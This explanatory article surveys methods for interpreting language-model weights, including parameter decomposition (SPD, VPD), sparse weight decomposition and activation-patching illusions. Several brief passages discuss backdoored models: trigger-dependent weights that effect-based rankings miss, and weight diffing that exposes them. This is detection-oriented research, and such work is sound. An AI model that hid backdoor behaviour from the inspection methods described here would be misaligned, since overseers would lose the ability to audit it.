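The edit affected some skills much more than others. OLMo-2 7B kept 95–106% of its original scores on tests of logical reasoning and 93–99% on questions whose answers were in an accompanying text. It kept 74–86% on questions it had to answer from memory, and only 66–74% on mathematics. In one word problem, the edited model set out every step correctly but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Accuracy fell most on facts about less common kinds of relation, including a 78% drop on the names of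 companies' chief executives.

Low curvature is therefore not a reliable sign of memorisation. Merullo and colleagues say their results don't show whether the model memorised its sums or has a precise method for arithmetic that little of the text requires. Average curvature measures how widely the model uses a direction, so a precise mechanism with a narrow purpose can rank as low as a memorised passage.

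### Looking at one input at a time

In *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) look for directions in weight space that matter a lot for some inputs and hardly at all for others, rather than averaging over inputs.

In one method, researchers pair each input with another chosen at random and measure the difference between the model's two outputs. They then calculate the gradient of this difference, which gives the change to the weights that would most quickly move the first output away from the second. They learn a set of weight directions so that combining a few of them approximates the gradient for any pair. They considered comparing each output with the average output instead, but this could blur patterns that occur in real outputs.

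They tested the method on a toy network that stores five features in two dimensions. It found five weight directions that closely matched the true ones, each writing and reading one feature. The SVD of the same network's writing matrix can return only two directions. When the researchers moved the weights along one of the five directions, the output for the matching feature changed most. However, they had set the number of directions to five, and in a real model nobody knows the right number. The directions also left 19% of the gradients unexplained, which the researchers attribute to interference when several features are active together.

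Gradients describe only the effect of small changes to the weights. In this toy network, the researchers could switch a feature off completely by moving the weights far enough along its direction, but they found this harder in networks with more complicated loss surfaces.

### Flat directions that curvature misses

Large networks have many weight settings with equally low loss, so their weights can change in some directions without raising the loss. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, studies models of this kind. A result of the theory is that the curvature of the loss at a single point isn't enough to determine how much the weights can vary in this way.

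Suppose a unit multiplies its input by a read weight r and then by a write weight w, and the best output is always zero. Its loss is (rw)². At r = w = 0, the curvature is zero in every direction, so neither weight appears to affect the loss. Changing either one alone leaves the loss at 0, but changing both to 1 raises it to 1.

Curvature also doesn't distinguish directions that are truly flat from those where the loss rises slowly at first. The table compares three ways the loss might depend on a single weight w.

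| Loss | Curvature at w = 0 | Range of w with loss below 10⁻⁴ | Range of w with loss below 10⁻⁸ | Learning coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 2 | ±0.01 | ±0.0001 | ½ |
| w⁴ | 0 | ±0.1 | ±0.01 | ¼ |
| Always 0 | 0 | Any | Any | 0 |

The local learning coefficient measures how quickly the acceptable region shrinks as we tolerate less loss. If the tolerance falls by a factor of k, the region shrinks by a factor of about k to the power of the coefficient. In the table, k is 10,000, so the region shrinks by a factor of 100 for w² and 10 for w⁴. The coefficient differs between the last two rows, even though they have the same curvature.

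Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their effectiveness score has this weakness, since it relies on the same quadratic approximation. The learning coefficient doesn't replace the score, because it gives one number for a whole model or for a part such as an attention head. It can help researchers decide which heads to study, but not which directions within them. Measuring helpfulness avoids the approximation, because researchers actually remove the weight. But if either of two weights is enough for a correct prediction, removing one at a time will make both look useless.

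### Results depend on the text

Effectiveness, helpfulness and curvature are averages over some collection of text, and even WeightLens runs the model on single tokens before accepting them. A ranking by effect therefore shows which weights the network uses on the inputs the researchers chose.

A weight's rank can change with the text used to measure its effect. Turner and colleagues used documents labelled as English or computer code, where a weight that predicts Chinese characters seldom has any effect. The same weight would rank much higher on a collection of Chinese text. In the single-weight study, the researchers tested their programs on new text, but only from the same source as the text used to write them.

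A backdoor is a more serious problem because the weights that produce it might have almost no effect until the trigger appears. If the text doesn't contain the trigger, a ranking by effect would put them near the bottom, among the interference weights. Subtracting the weights before fine-tuning from those after it avoids this, because the difference includes the backdoor even if the text never triggers it.

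Interference weights may also matter on unusual inputs. One hypothesis is that they help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a network fail. Olah and colleagues think researchers can probably ignore most interference weights when studying whether a model's aims are safe, but they say this idea needs serious scrutiny.

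## Splitting weights into parts that can be removed separately

Ranking weights by their effect helps only if the units being ranked are good, as Turner and colleagues concluded about their tiny transformer. Another approach is to state what a good unit must do, then search for units that do it. Researchers call this parameter decomposition when the units are pieces of the weights. Bushnaq, for example, suggested starting by splitting the weights into simple circuits.

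### Four requirements

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, set four requirements for the parts of a network:

- The parts add up to the network's weights.
- The network needs only a few of them on any one input.
- Every set of parts that includes the needed ones gives the network's output.
- Each part is simple.

Without the last requirement, treating the whole network as a single part would be enough. The requirement that few parts are needed assumes that the network uses different parts for different inputs. A network that used all of its parts for every input couldn't be divided this way.

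Researchers can use the requirements to choose between two exact descriptions of the same matrix. The matrix from the cat and dog example has outputs 3a + b and a + 3b. One analyst splits it by input, into a part that reads a and writes (3, 1) and a part that reads b and writes (1, 3). Another splits it into a part that reads a + b and writes (2, 2) and a part that reads a − b and writes (1, −1). Both splits add up to the matrix, and their parts are equally simple.

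If a and b rarely occur together and later layers use the two outputs separately, the split by input usually needs one part, while the split into a + b and a − b needs two. If later layers only add the two outputs together, the a − b part contributes 1 − 1 = 0 to the total, so it can always be removed, and the a + b part is enough for every input. Which split best meets the requirements therefore depends on which inputs occur and what later layers do with the outputs, not just on the four weights.

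### Why removing parts together is too weak a test

Bushnaq and colleagues count parts of a network's weights as unnecessary on an input only if the output stays the same when any combination of them is removed, fully or partly. Checking only that the output stays the same when they are all removed at once is too weak a test. Take a network with a single weight of 2, which outputs 2x, and split the weight into parts of 2, 5 and −5. Removing the 5 and the −5 together changes nothing, so both seem unnecessary. But removing only the 5 gives −3x, and removing half of it gives −0.5x. Bushnaq and colleagues would therefore count all three parts as needed, and this split would score badly for needing so many.

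If parts can cancel each other out, some decompositions will explain nothing. Suppose the same network has three training inputs. We could invent a part for each input, each with a weight of 2, and add a remainder of −4 so that the total is still 2. We then declare that each input needs only its own part. Removing the other three parts together is harmless, since 2 + 2 − 4 = 0. In a large network, we could build the same kind of set, which would be a lookup table of the training data, using the weights only to calculate the remainder.

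The stricter test reveals the trick because keeping the parts for two of the inputs and removing the rest gives an output of 4x instead of 2x. A decomposition that passes the stricter test also lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of parts explains the output on one input and another set explains it on a second input, the two sets together still give the right output on both.

### From attribution to random removal

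Dan Braun and colleagues introduced the first such method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in early 2025. Each part is a complete set of weights for the network. For each input, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each part contributes, then runs the network with only the k highest-scoring parts. Training adjusts the parts so that these few reproduce the output, all the parts add up to the original weights, and each part has low rank.

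*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) describes three problems with APD. It needs too much memory, since splitting a model with 67 million weights into 10,000 parts would mean storing 670 billion numbers. It recovers the right parts only within a narrow range of settings, and researchers must choose in advance how many parts the model uses at once (k), which they seldom know for a real model. It also relies on gradients, which are often a poor guide to what would happen if a part were removed.

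Their replacement, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), makes each part a single read–write pair within one matrix, so a part of a 768 × 768 matrix takes 1,536 numbers. Instead of fixing k, SPD trains small helper networks to predict each part's causal importance on each input. This is a number from 0 to 1, where 0 means we can remove any amount of the part without changing the output, and 1 means we can't remove any of it.

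During training, a helper network predicts how important each part is. SPD weakens each part by a random amount, but never below its predicted importance, and penalises any change in the output. This discourages the helper network from rating useful parts too low, because weakening them would change the output. SPD also penalises high importance values, to discourage the helper network from rating every part at 1, the maximum.

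The researchers tested SPD on small networks whose mechanisms they already knew:

- the 2022 toy model of superposition, in which each feature should have its own part;
- the same model with an identity matrix added in the middle, which passes its input on unchanged;
- a model of "compressed computation", designed to fit many functions into fewer neurons;
- two models that spread each calculation over several layers, one deeper than the other.

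SPD recovered the known mechanisms in every model tested, including the identity-matrix model and the deeper model, which had been too difficult for APD. Unlike SVD, SPD can split a matrix into more parts than the matrix has dimensions, which lets it recover mechanisms in superposition. Other researchers applied SPD to a toy transformer and found induction heads, which continue repeated sequences.

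In larger models, removing parts at random can miss combinations that change the output. Suppose the output changes only when 20 particular parts are all below half strength. If each part's strength is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, only about one random draw in a million will change the output. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained decompositions without a stronger test, they could find removals of supposedly unneeded parts that made the output worse than random.

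### How adversarial parameter decomposition works

Goodfire published the next version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), in May 2026. It adds an opponent that searches for the most damaging removals. VPD writes each matrix as

W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + Δ,

where each part reads a direction V and writes a direction U, and Δ is whatever the parts leave out. Including Δ makes the total exact. VPD always treats Δ as unneeded, so the parts have to do the work.

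A separate network predicts the causal importance g of every part at every token position. From that, VPD calculates how much of the part to keep:

m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r is between 0 and 1. If g is 1, then m is 1 whatever r is, so the part stays whole. If g is 0, m equals r and can take any value. VPD multiplies each part by its m, adds them up to get an altered matrix, and runs the model with that matrix in place of the original.

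Training minimises a weighted sum of five losses:

1. **Random removal.** VPD draws each r at random and measures the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and the altered model's.
2. **Adversarial removal.** The measure is the same, but an optimiser chooses the r values to make the divergence as large as it can.
3. **Number of needed parts.** This is the average over token positions of Σ|g|ᵖ, summed over the parts.
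4. **Frequency of use.** This is the average over token positions of Σ|g|ᵖ log₂(1 + n), where n is a part's total |g|ᵖ over the batch of text.
5. **Size of the remainder.** This is the average squared entry of Δ.

The power p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. When p is 2, an importance of 0.1 adds a penalty of only 0.01, which makes the early stages easier. By the time p reaches 0.4, the same importance adds a penalty of about 0.4, so training pushes small values towards zero.

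The frequency loss is included because a read–write pair can still do two jobs. If one circuit reads "cat", another reads "car", and both write the same direction, their sum is also a single read–write pair. Counting needed parts doesn't favor separating them. If the combined part is fully needed at 1,000 positions, its frequency loss is 1,000 × log₂(1,001), or about 9,970. Two separate parts, each fully needed at 500 positions, have a lower total loss of about 8,970, so the frequency loss favors separating them.

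The opponent must not be too strong, because even unused circuits add some interference. Suppose 1,000 unused circuits each add either 0.01 or −0.01 to an output at random. Together they typically shift it by about 0.3, but an opponent that removed only the negative ones would shift it by about 5. The evaluation therefore makes the opponent use the same r for a part throughout a batch of text, so that it can't tailor its choices to a single input. A damaging choice then points to a fault that affects many inputs.

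### A small language model in 9,972 parts

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. They decomposed 24 matrices, all except those that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into token scores. They allowed 38,912 parts, of which 9,972 were still in use at the end of training. On average, 205 parts had an importance above zero at each token position. A full SVD of the same matrices would give 18,432 pairs but would not show which ones the model needs on a given input.

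The table shows how well the model predicts text with different sets of parts kept and the rest removed. The last column gives the share of the original training run that the model had completed when it had the same loss.

| Parts kept | Loss | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| All parts, with random removal | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
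| Only parts with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each part scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The parts add up to almost the same model as the original. Keeping only the needed parts raises the loss to the level the model had reached after about an eighth of its training. The figure was 10% in an earlier study that replaced one layer of GPT-4 with a 16-million-feature SAE, although the two models may not be comparable on this measure. Randomly removing unneeded parts does less harm than removing all of them completely, which suggests that they still contribute something as a group.

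The opponent does much more damage:

| Steps taken by the opponent | Divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

Setting all the decomposed matrices to zero gives a divergence of about 67. So a thorough search can find parts that are unneeded according to VPD but whose removal ruins the model, which means the third requirement holds only approximately. Bushnaq and colleagues think the decomposition could be made much more robust, but they don't know how much robustness is enough. They suggest checking whether it still holds under the removals that someone would realistically want to make.

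A search for the parts behind a prediction can mislead if it only tests removing all the other parts completely. In one example, the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost". The researchers looked for the smallest set of parts that preserved this prediction when everything else was completely removed. They found six parts, which formed two neat pathways: one carried the information that a princess is female, and the other detected a verb. With only these six, the probability rose to 0.895. But it fell below 0.0005 in an adversarial test, where the amount of each other part to keep was chosen to disrupt the prediction. A search that included this kind of test kept 150 parts, and the probability under adversarial testing was 0.443.

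The six-part account is easy to understand but leaves out most of what the model does, including whatever suppresses competing predictions. The researchers expect the same problem in other studies that look for small circuits by removing the rest of the model. A good score with the rest of the model switched off may therefore be weak evidence that a circuit is complete.

### Comparison with transcoders

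The researchers compared VPD with ordinary transcoders and with cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several later layers. They replaced all four MLP layers at once. For the same number of active units, VPD raised the loss less than the transcoders did, whether the researchers counted units per matrix, units per MLP layer or the weights in those units.

However, VPD learns to preserve the model's final output, while transcoders usually learn to reproduce each layer's activations. When the researchers trained and tested the methods on matched objectives, VPD's lead disappeared, so shorter descriptions are not a reason to prefer it. VPD did have the useful property of adapting better than the transcoders when the test used a different objective from the training.

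VPD and transcoders differed most clearly in how they responded to a larger dictionary. Larger transcoders often split one broad feature into several narrow ones, and the number of features in use grew almost in proportion to the number available. The researchers ran VPD with half, one, two and four times the original number of available parts. Each time, about 6,500 to 7,000 parts were active at least once per million tokens, and the loss and the number of needed parts stayed roughly constant. VPD can't easily split a part into narrow copies, because random or adversarial removal would leave several copies partly switched on and make the output too large.

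To test whether units had a clear meaning, the researchers had a language model pick out the passage that didn't activate a given unit. VPD's parts scored about as well as those of transcoders trained layer by layer, when importance values below 0.1 were ignored. Heap and colleagues' results with random networks are a reason not to rely heavily on such scores.

### Parts that span several attention heads

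VPD decomposes the query matrices of all the heads in a layer together, so a part can belong to several heads. The same applies to the key, value and output matrices. If x is the current token's vector and y an earlier token's, the score in one head is a sum over pairs of query and key parts:

(V_Q · x)(U_Qᵀ R U_K)(V_K · y).

V_Q and V_K are the directions that the two parts read, and R is the rotation for the distance between the tokens. The middle term measures how strongly the two parts interact. Changing a head's internal coordinates in a way that preserves its scores does not change this term, so the researchers avoid the problem with interpreting single columns of W_Q.

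In the model's second attention layer, one query part was needed on 96.7% of tokens and one key part on 99.8%. In several heads, the two interacted most strongly at short distances. Ablating the query part greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that normally attended to them strongly, while ablating the other query parts made no visible difference. A researcher studying heads separately would probably have described one head as attending to the previous token and missed that others share the mechanism.

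The same query part also interacts with a key part for punctuation, line breaks and a few common words, which is needed on 16% of tokens. Another query part responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". It is usually needed only when "it", "there" or "here" comes earlier, and it works mainly through one head and to a lesser extent through a second.

Most query and key parts have weights in every head, but this is weak evidence that the heads share a calculation, because a read–write pair for the whole matrix spans all the heads unless training makes some of its weights zero. The ablation is stronger evidence because it shows that the same part affects attention in different heads.

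### Editing a part for emoticons

The researchers also tested whether they could change the model's behaviour by editing a single part. They found six parts in one MLP matrix that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but respond little or not at all to the same character elsewhere. They replaced one part's write direction with the direction for the token "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

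For comparison, they trained LoRA updates to do the same thing. With ten examples, LoRA disturbed the surrounding text less than the manual edit but other text more. With 947 examples, it did better on both measures. The training examples came from positions where the chosen part was needed, so this baseline also relied on the decomposition.

The edit shows that the part's effect is fairly specific and can be predicted from its read and write directions. Bushnaq and colleagues say they picked this example because the model seemed to have a few parts used only for emoticons, so the example doesn't show how many other parts would be as easy to edit.

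### Whether the parts are the model's own mechanisms

SPD's success on toy models shows that this kind of method can find separate mechanisms when they exist. But researchers designed those models to have separate mechanisms, and a language model might not have them. The stable number of parts that VPD finds is better evidence about a language model, because it shows that VPD doesn't simply use every part its dictionary has room for.

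The parts still depend on other settings. If the penalty on needed parts is too strong, too few remain to reproduce the output, and if it is too weak, too many are active at once. The figure of 205 per position therefore depends on how the researchers balanced accuracy against using fewer parts, as well as on the model. If the frequency penalty is too weak, VPD tends to find fewer parts, each with more unrelated meanings, so someone who finds a polysemantic part can't immediately tell whether the model combines two jobs there or the combination results from the setting.

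A minor implementation choice can create false structure. SPD split parts that should have stayed whole when its penalty on importance was too high. Bushnaq and colleagues later found that this unnecessary splitting largely disappeared when they stopped the masks from going below zero.

Circuits that are always active together are a more basic problem for VPD. Suppose every input to the cat and dog matrix contains varying amounts of both a and b, and later layers always need both outputs. Whether the matrix is split by input or by sum and difference, both parts are then needed every time. The opponent has no unneeded part to remove from either split, and all five losses are the same for both, so VPD can't distinguish between them.

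A reader of the VPD paper suggested that the method relies on each part mattering for only a few tokens. One of the researchers replied that VPD can find parts needed almost everywhere, such as those that attend to recent tokens, but would have trouble separating many circuits in one layer that are all used at every position. VPD can separate circuits more easily if they are not always used together.

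The rank-one constraint can also split a single mechanism into pieces. For example, one of SPD's toy models contains an identity matrix whose singular values are all equal and which is meaningful only as a whole. VPD has a further step to group parts into larger components, based only on whether they are needed at the same token position, so it could miss the connection between an induction head's query and key parts, which work at different positions. The researchers didn't tune this step carefully and seldom used it, because most individual parts already seemed interpretable.

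Based on its published dimensions, the network that predicts causal importance has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it describes. It also receives activations from every layer and from later tokens in the passage, which the model can't use when making a prediction. A short list of 205 needed parts doesn't explain how the model comes to use those parts and not others. The researchers also acknowledge that their graphs show how strongly one part influences another but don't contain enough information to compute the model's output.

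Like rankings by effect, VPD can't identify a backdoor's weights if the trigger never appears in the text. Keeping the remainder small encourages including those weights in the parts, but it doesn't encourage separating them from other weights.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* describes the trained weights directly instead of decomposing them. This avoids the debate over whether the parts found by a decomposition reflect the model's computation or the objective used to find them.

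Bushnaq and colleagues call parts that meet all four requirements strong candidates for a network's true mechanisms, but they add in a footnote that one would first have to accept that such mechanisms exist in non-toy networks. They point out that a short list of weights is only a stand-in for a short description of the calculation, and that nobody has a general measure of how simple a part is. VPD's results support the more limited claim that the parts are useful units for predicting what happens when someone removes or edits pieces of this model, within the range of removals it can withstand.

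### Sparse weight decomposition

A rival method from August 2026 has a different idea of simplicity. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate a matrix as a product of two matrices that consist mostly of zeros:

W ≈ AB.

Each unit reads through one column of A and writes through one row of B. It connects to only some of the input and output coordinates, whereas VPD's parts can connect to all of them. For example, one MLP matrix in GPT-2 small has 3,072 inputs and 768 outputs, so a read–write pair that connects to all of them has 3,840 weights. With the sparsity set at one half, the method splits this matrix into 768 units with an average of 1,536 non-zero weights each.

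The standard version fits A and B to match the matrix's outputs on a sample of activations. It improves A and B in turn, keeping only a fixed number of non-zero entries. Since it doesn't train a network to predict importance, it needs little data. For the GPT-2 matrix, 16,384 tokens were enough to keep the rise in loss below 0.001. The transcoders used for comparison needed about two million tokens to reach a similar loss.

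The researchers then looked for small sets of units that could perform specific tasks, such as choosing a year later than one already mentioned. Across GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5-27B, sparse units generally needed fewer non-zero weights than transcoder features or VPD parts to preserve the same performance. In one test on years, a sparser version needed 12,303 weights, while a transcoder needed 184,320 (48 features with 3,840 weights each). The sparse method also needed fewer units in most of these tests, though the results were more mixed when the researchers replaced a whole MLP layer.

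The comparison provides little evidence about VPD as Bushnaq and colleagues designed it. The original version couldn't match the other methods' accuracy when applied to one matrix, even after 1.6 billion tokens, so Yan and colleagues used a modified version for the task tests. They trained this version to reproduce the matrix's outputs with each part scaled by its importance, and its stated objective doesn't include removing parts randomly or adversarially. The tests therefore compared sparse units with a form of VPD that lacked its main safeguard against parts that cancel each other out. Sparse weight decomposition has no such safeguard either.

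The zero-data variant drops the activations and makes AB as close as possible to W. With three quarters fewer non-zero entries than W, it had a relative error in the weights of 0.366, compared with 0.415 for the standard version. The standard version preserved the model's predictions better at high sparsity, because it concentrated on inputs that actually occur. Units from the zero-data variant could still support some tasks. In a less sparse version, three units in a single matrix preserved 96% of the model's performance on a test about code documentation, though the rest of the model was left intact and may account for much of that performance.

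The zero-data variant, like ranking by singular value, doesn't need text that contains a backdoor's trigger, but it doesn't account for which inputs are common or what later layers do with the output. Yan and colleagues suggest, as future work, applying it repeatedly during training to see how circuits develop.

Sparsity also depends on the choice of axes. Neurons are a privileged basis, so it makes sense to favour units that read from only a few of them. But the same units write to the residual stream, and rotating the stream would change which write directions contain many zeros. The method could then return different units for two models that differ only by this rotation. VPD's removal tests don't have this problem, since rotating a part along with the rest of the model doesn't change the effect of removing it.

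Yan and colleagues accept that their units aren't unique and can depend on the objective, the sample of activations, the starting point and the number of non-zero weights allowed. When they replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small, errors accumulated and the loss reached 3.90. Training the non-zero weights on more text lowered the loss to 3.44, about the same as that of a model trained from the start to be sparse. But the weights were trained to predict text rather than to match the original matrices, so the adjusted units may no longer reflect how the original model computes its predictions.

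## How expecting an answer shapes what is found

Researchers usually have some idea of what they will find before they look at weights. For example, Yan and colleagues compared sparse units with transcoder features and VPD parts on tasks they had chosen in advance, such as picking a later year. Expectations can give researchers a place to start in a network that is too large to read. They can also influence the result at several points, including the choice of tool for translating weights into words and the objective used in a search.

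### Reading weights as words

In 2022, researchers labelled GPT-2's singular directions by projecting them onto the vocabulary. This method produces a list of top tokens for any direction, but the list shows only the effect the direction would have if the model added it to the residual stream and ran no further layers. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the same limit in the logit lens, which projects activations onto the vocabulary and shows only their direct effect on the output.

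A direction can matter without directly affecting the output. Suppose an early neuron writes the direction u, and a later neuron reads u and writes w, which raises the score of "]]". Projecting w onto the vocabulary gives "]]", but projecting u gives whichever tokens happen to have vectors near u. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes a real example in a small model of Python code. One coordinate of the model's residual stream holds the nesting depth of the current list, and a later attention head reads that number to determine whether the model outputs "]" or "]]". No token means "two lists deep", so a list of words would describe this coordinate badly even though its function is clear.

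In GPT-2 medium, the word lists lost their themes towards the early layers. Those layers are the furthest from the output, so the method could produce this pattern even if every layer had an equally clear function. The researchers' standard may have added to the pattern, because they counted a direction as interpretable only if about 70–80% of its top tokens fitted one theme, and they rejected vague cases, which were most common in early layers. Many of the early directions they could interpret grouped tokens by form, such as adverbs ending in "-ly", punctuation and word fragments, so a search for subject matter probably misses some of what early layers do. To find out whether an unreadable direction has a function, researchers need to follow it through the later layers, as the Jacobian lens does, or check which later weights read it.

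### Circuits found on one task

A researcher who wants to know how a model closes quotation marks will run it on prompts that need a closing quotation mark and name its parts after what they do there. The same part may do something else on other text. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* points out that one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each.

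Gao and colleagues' circuit for closing strings shows how much one task can leave out. An early layer computes whether a token opens a string and whether its quotation mark is single or double. A later head uses the first result to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. Training had forced most of the model's weights to zero, leaving very few connections, yet the circuit uses only nine of the 41 that link its four components to the rest of the network. The other 32 may matter on other text, but studying this task doesn't reveal how. When the researchers looked at the components' activity on the model's full training data, some had exactly one meaning and others didn't.

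Labels based on examples have the same weakness. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2021 study of BERT by Bolukbasi and colleagues. In that study, the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron could suggest one meaning in one dataset and a conflicting meaning in another. A researcher with only one of the datasets would have had no reason to doubt the label.

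### A search that creates its own effect

To test whether a direction carries some piece of information, researchers often use activation patching. They run a model on two prompts, copy part of an activation from the first run into the second, and see whether the output changes as expected. If the activations are a and b, copying only the component along a direction v of length 1 gives

b′ = b + (v·a − v·b)v.

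Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradients to find the direction along which patching a model's activations best produces the expected change. Makelov and colleagues showed that DAS can find a direction that produces this change even though the model doesn't normally use it.

Two coordinates are enough to see how. The first coordinate differs between the prompts, but no later layer reads it. Later layers do read the second coordinate, but it is zero on every ordinary prompt. Makelov and colleagues call the first coordinate causally disconnected and the second dormant. Let a = (1, 0) and b = (−1, 0):

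| What the experimenter copies | New activation | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | (1, 0) | None |
| Second coordinate | (−1, 0) | None |
| Both coordinates | (1, 0) | None |
| Component along (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | Yes |

In the last row, the difference in the disconnected coordinate has set the dormant coordinate to 1, a value it did not have on either prompt. An experimenter who looked only at the output would conclude that the diagonal direction carries the information.

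Makelov and colleagues found this effect in GPT-2 small. They used sentences like "Mary and John went shopping, and John gave some milk to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Earlier work had shown that some attention heads pass on the position of the repeated name, and that later heads use it to pick the other name. The researchers ran DAS twice to find a direction for this position, once among the neurons of an MLP layer and once in the residual stream after that layer. They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names. The table shows how much the right name's lead over the wrong one fell, where 100% means a tie, and how often the model's preference switched.

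| What they patched | Fall in lead | Preference switched |
|---|---|---|
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Patching the whole MLP layer slightly increased the right name's lead, so the layer doesn't normally supply the position. Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on a component that the layer's output weights map to zero. The researchers even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random matrices. The residual stream direction passed the same checks.

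GPT-2 small's MLP layers have 3,072 neurons but write to only 768 dimensions, so activity along at least 2,304 independent directions among the neurons doesn't change the layer's output. Activity along many of these directions still varies with the input. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect the effect wherever an unused MLP layer sits between two parts of the model that communicate through the residual stream. They recommend searching in the residual stream, because everything the later layers receive passes through it.

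The result also applies to edits of the weights. If a patch adds cv to an MLP layer's neuron activations u, the output of the writing matrix W changes from Wu to Wu + cWv. Adding a single read–write pair to the matrix instead, so that it becomes W + (cWv)rᵀ with r chosen so that r·u = 1, gives the same output. In GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues found patches that changed which fact the model recalled, although patching the whole MLP layer had almost no effect. They showed that the matching weight edits worked about as well. An edit can therefore write a new fact into a matrix that never stored the old one. This may explain why a 2023 study found that editing a fact works whether or not the edited layer stores it.

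### Disagreement over the word "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues called the effect an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the term in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argued that the search had found a fact about how the network's activations and weights fit together, and that the proposed check would also reject correct directions. Atticus Geiger is an author of both papers.

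Their example is a network with three hidden units. For an input x, the units hold x, 0 and x, and their output weights are 0, 2 and 1, so the output is x. The third unit clearly carries x to the output. If we run the network on 1 and copy in the third unit's value from a run on 5, the output is 5, as it should be. But part of that unit's direction, (0, −0.4, 0.8), has no effect on the output. When Wu and colleagues patched along only the remaining part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), the output was 1.8, so the correct direction failed the check.

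This failure occurs because the patching formula assumes a length of 1, while the remaining part has a length of about 0.45. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the failure worse, but rescaling the part to length 1 returns the output to 5. The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also gives 5, by activating the dormant second unit. With only one output, the check can't distinguish the two directions, so we can't conclude much from the example about GPT-2, where an MLP layer writes to hundreds of dimensions.

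Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. They regard a direction that switches 4.2% of preferences as a failure to find anything, and they note that the fall in the lead can exaggerate an effect. If the right name's probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, its lead halves but the prediction stays the same. In the experiment on facts, each direction was found using one pair of facts and tested on that same pair, so it would probably not work for other pairs. Makelov and colleagues themselves report that the effect seems strongest when a search overfits a small dataset.

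In the longer version of their paper, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), Makelov and colleagues accept that linear algebra in a sense makes such directions inevitable. They still distrust them as explanations, because the effect disappears without the disconnected part. One of the researchers who wrote the reply has since granted that a pathway may exist mathematically but be irrelevant if no input can ever activate it. Relevance is what matters when choosing what to interpret, and a direction of this kind shows what the weights could do with an unusual activation, which differs from what they do with ordinary ones.

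Later results broadened the concern. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that nonlinear searches that are powerful enough can find arbitrary structure in a network. Grant and colleagues reported in 2026 that interventions always push activations away from their natural values to some extent, and developed a version of DAS that reduces this shift.

### Labellers that find a theme in anything

Automatic labelling saves researchers from deciding by hand whether a word list has a theme, but the automatic labels can be biased too. In 2022, GPT-3's answers depended heavily on the examples in its prompt. If too many of the example lists had a theme, it invented themes for lists that clearly had none. If too few did, it called every list meaningless. When the prompt included an example about fire, it tended to label other lists as being about fire too. Asking it several times didn't help, because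 it confidently repeated its wrong answers.

Errors like these can greatly change the number of directions reported as interpretable. Suppose 30 of 100 directions have a real theme and the labeller identifies all 30. If it also wrongly assigns a theme to half of the other 70, it reports 65 interpretable directions. If it does so for a tenth of those 70, it reports 37.

The researchers responded by using examples that mostly had no theme and by adding a second prompt in which GPT-3 checked its own answers, though this check also rejected some sensible labels. They had no correct answers to compare the labels with, and they sometimes preferred GPT-3's judgement to their own.

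The prompt may also explain why the strongest MLP directions were harder for the human labellers to interpret than the rest, but not for GPT-3. Those directions often produce lists of very common words, and one of the examples in the prompt was a list containing "the", "and", "a" and "of", with the answer that most of these words are prepositions. The prompt therefore gave GPT-3 an example of a theme for the kind of list that the human labellers rejected.

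Today's labellers are much better, but a good labeller with many attempts can still fit an explanation to noise. That probably happened in the July 2026 study of single weights, where most of the explanations that initially passed for dense models failed the strictest test on new text. An accurate label can also be unhelpful. Wu and colleagues cite a 2023 assessment of GPT-4's explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL, which found that some neurons whose activity closely followed a concept had little or no effect on predictions that depended on that concept.

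### Small circuits that may not be the model's own

Researchers also expect a good explanation to be small, and they can build this expectation into training. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. The sparsest models kept about one weight in 1,000. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

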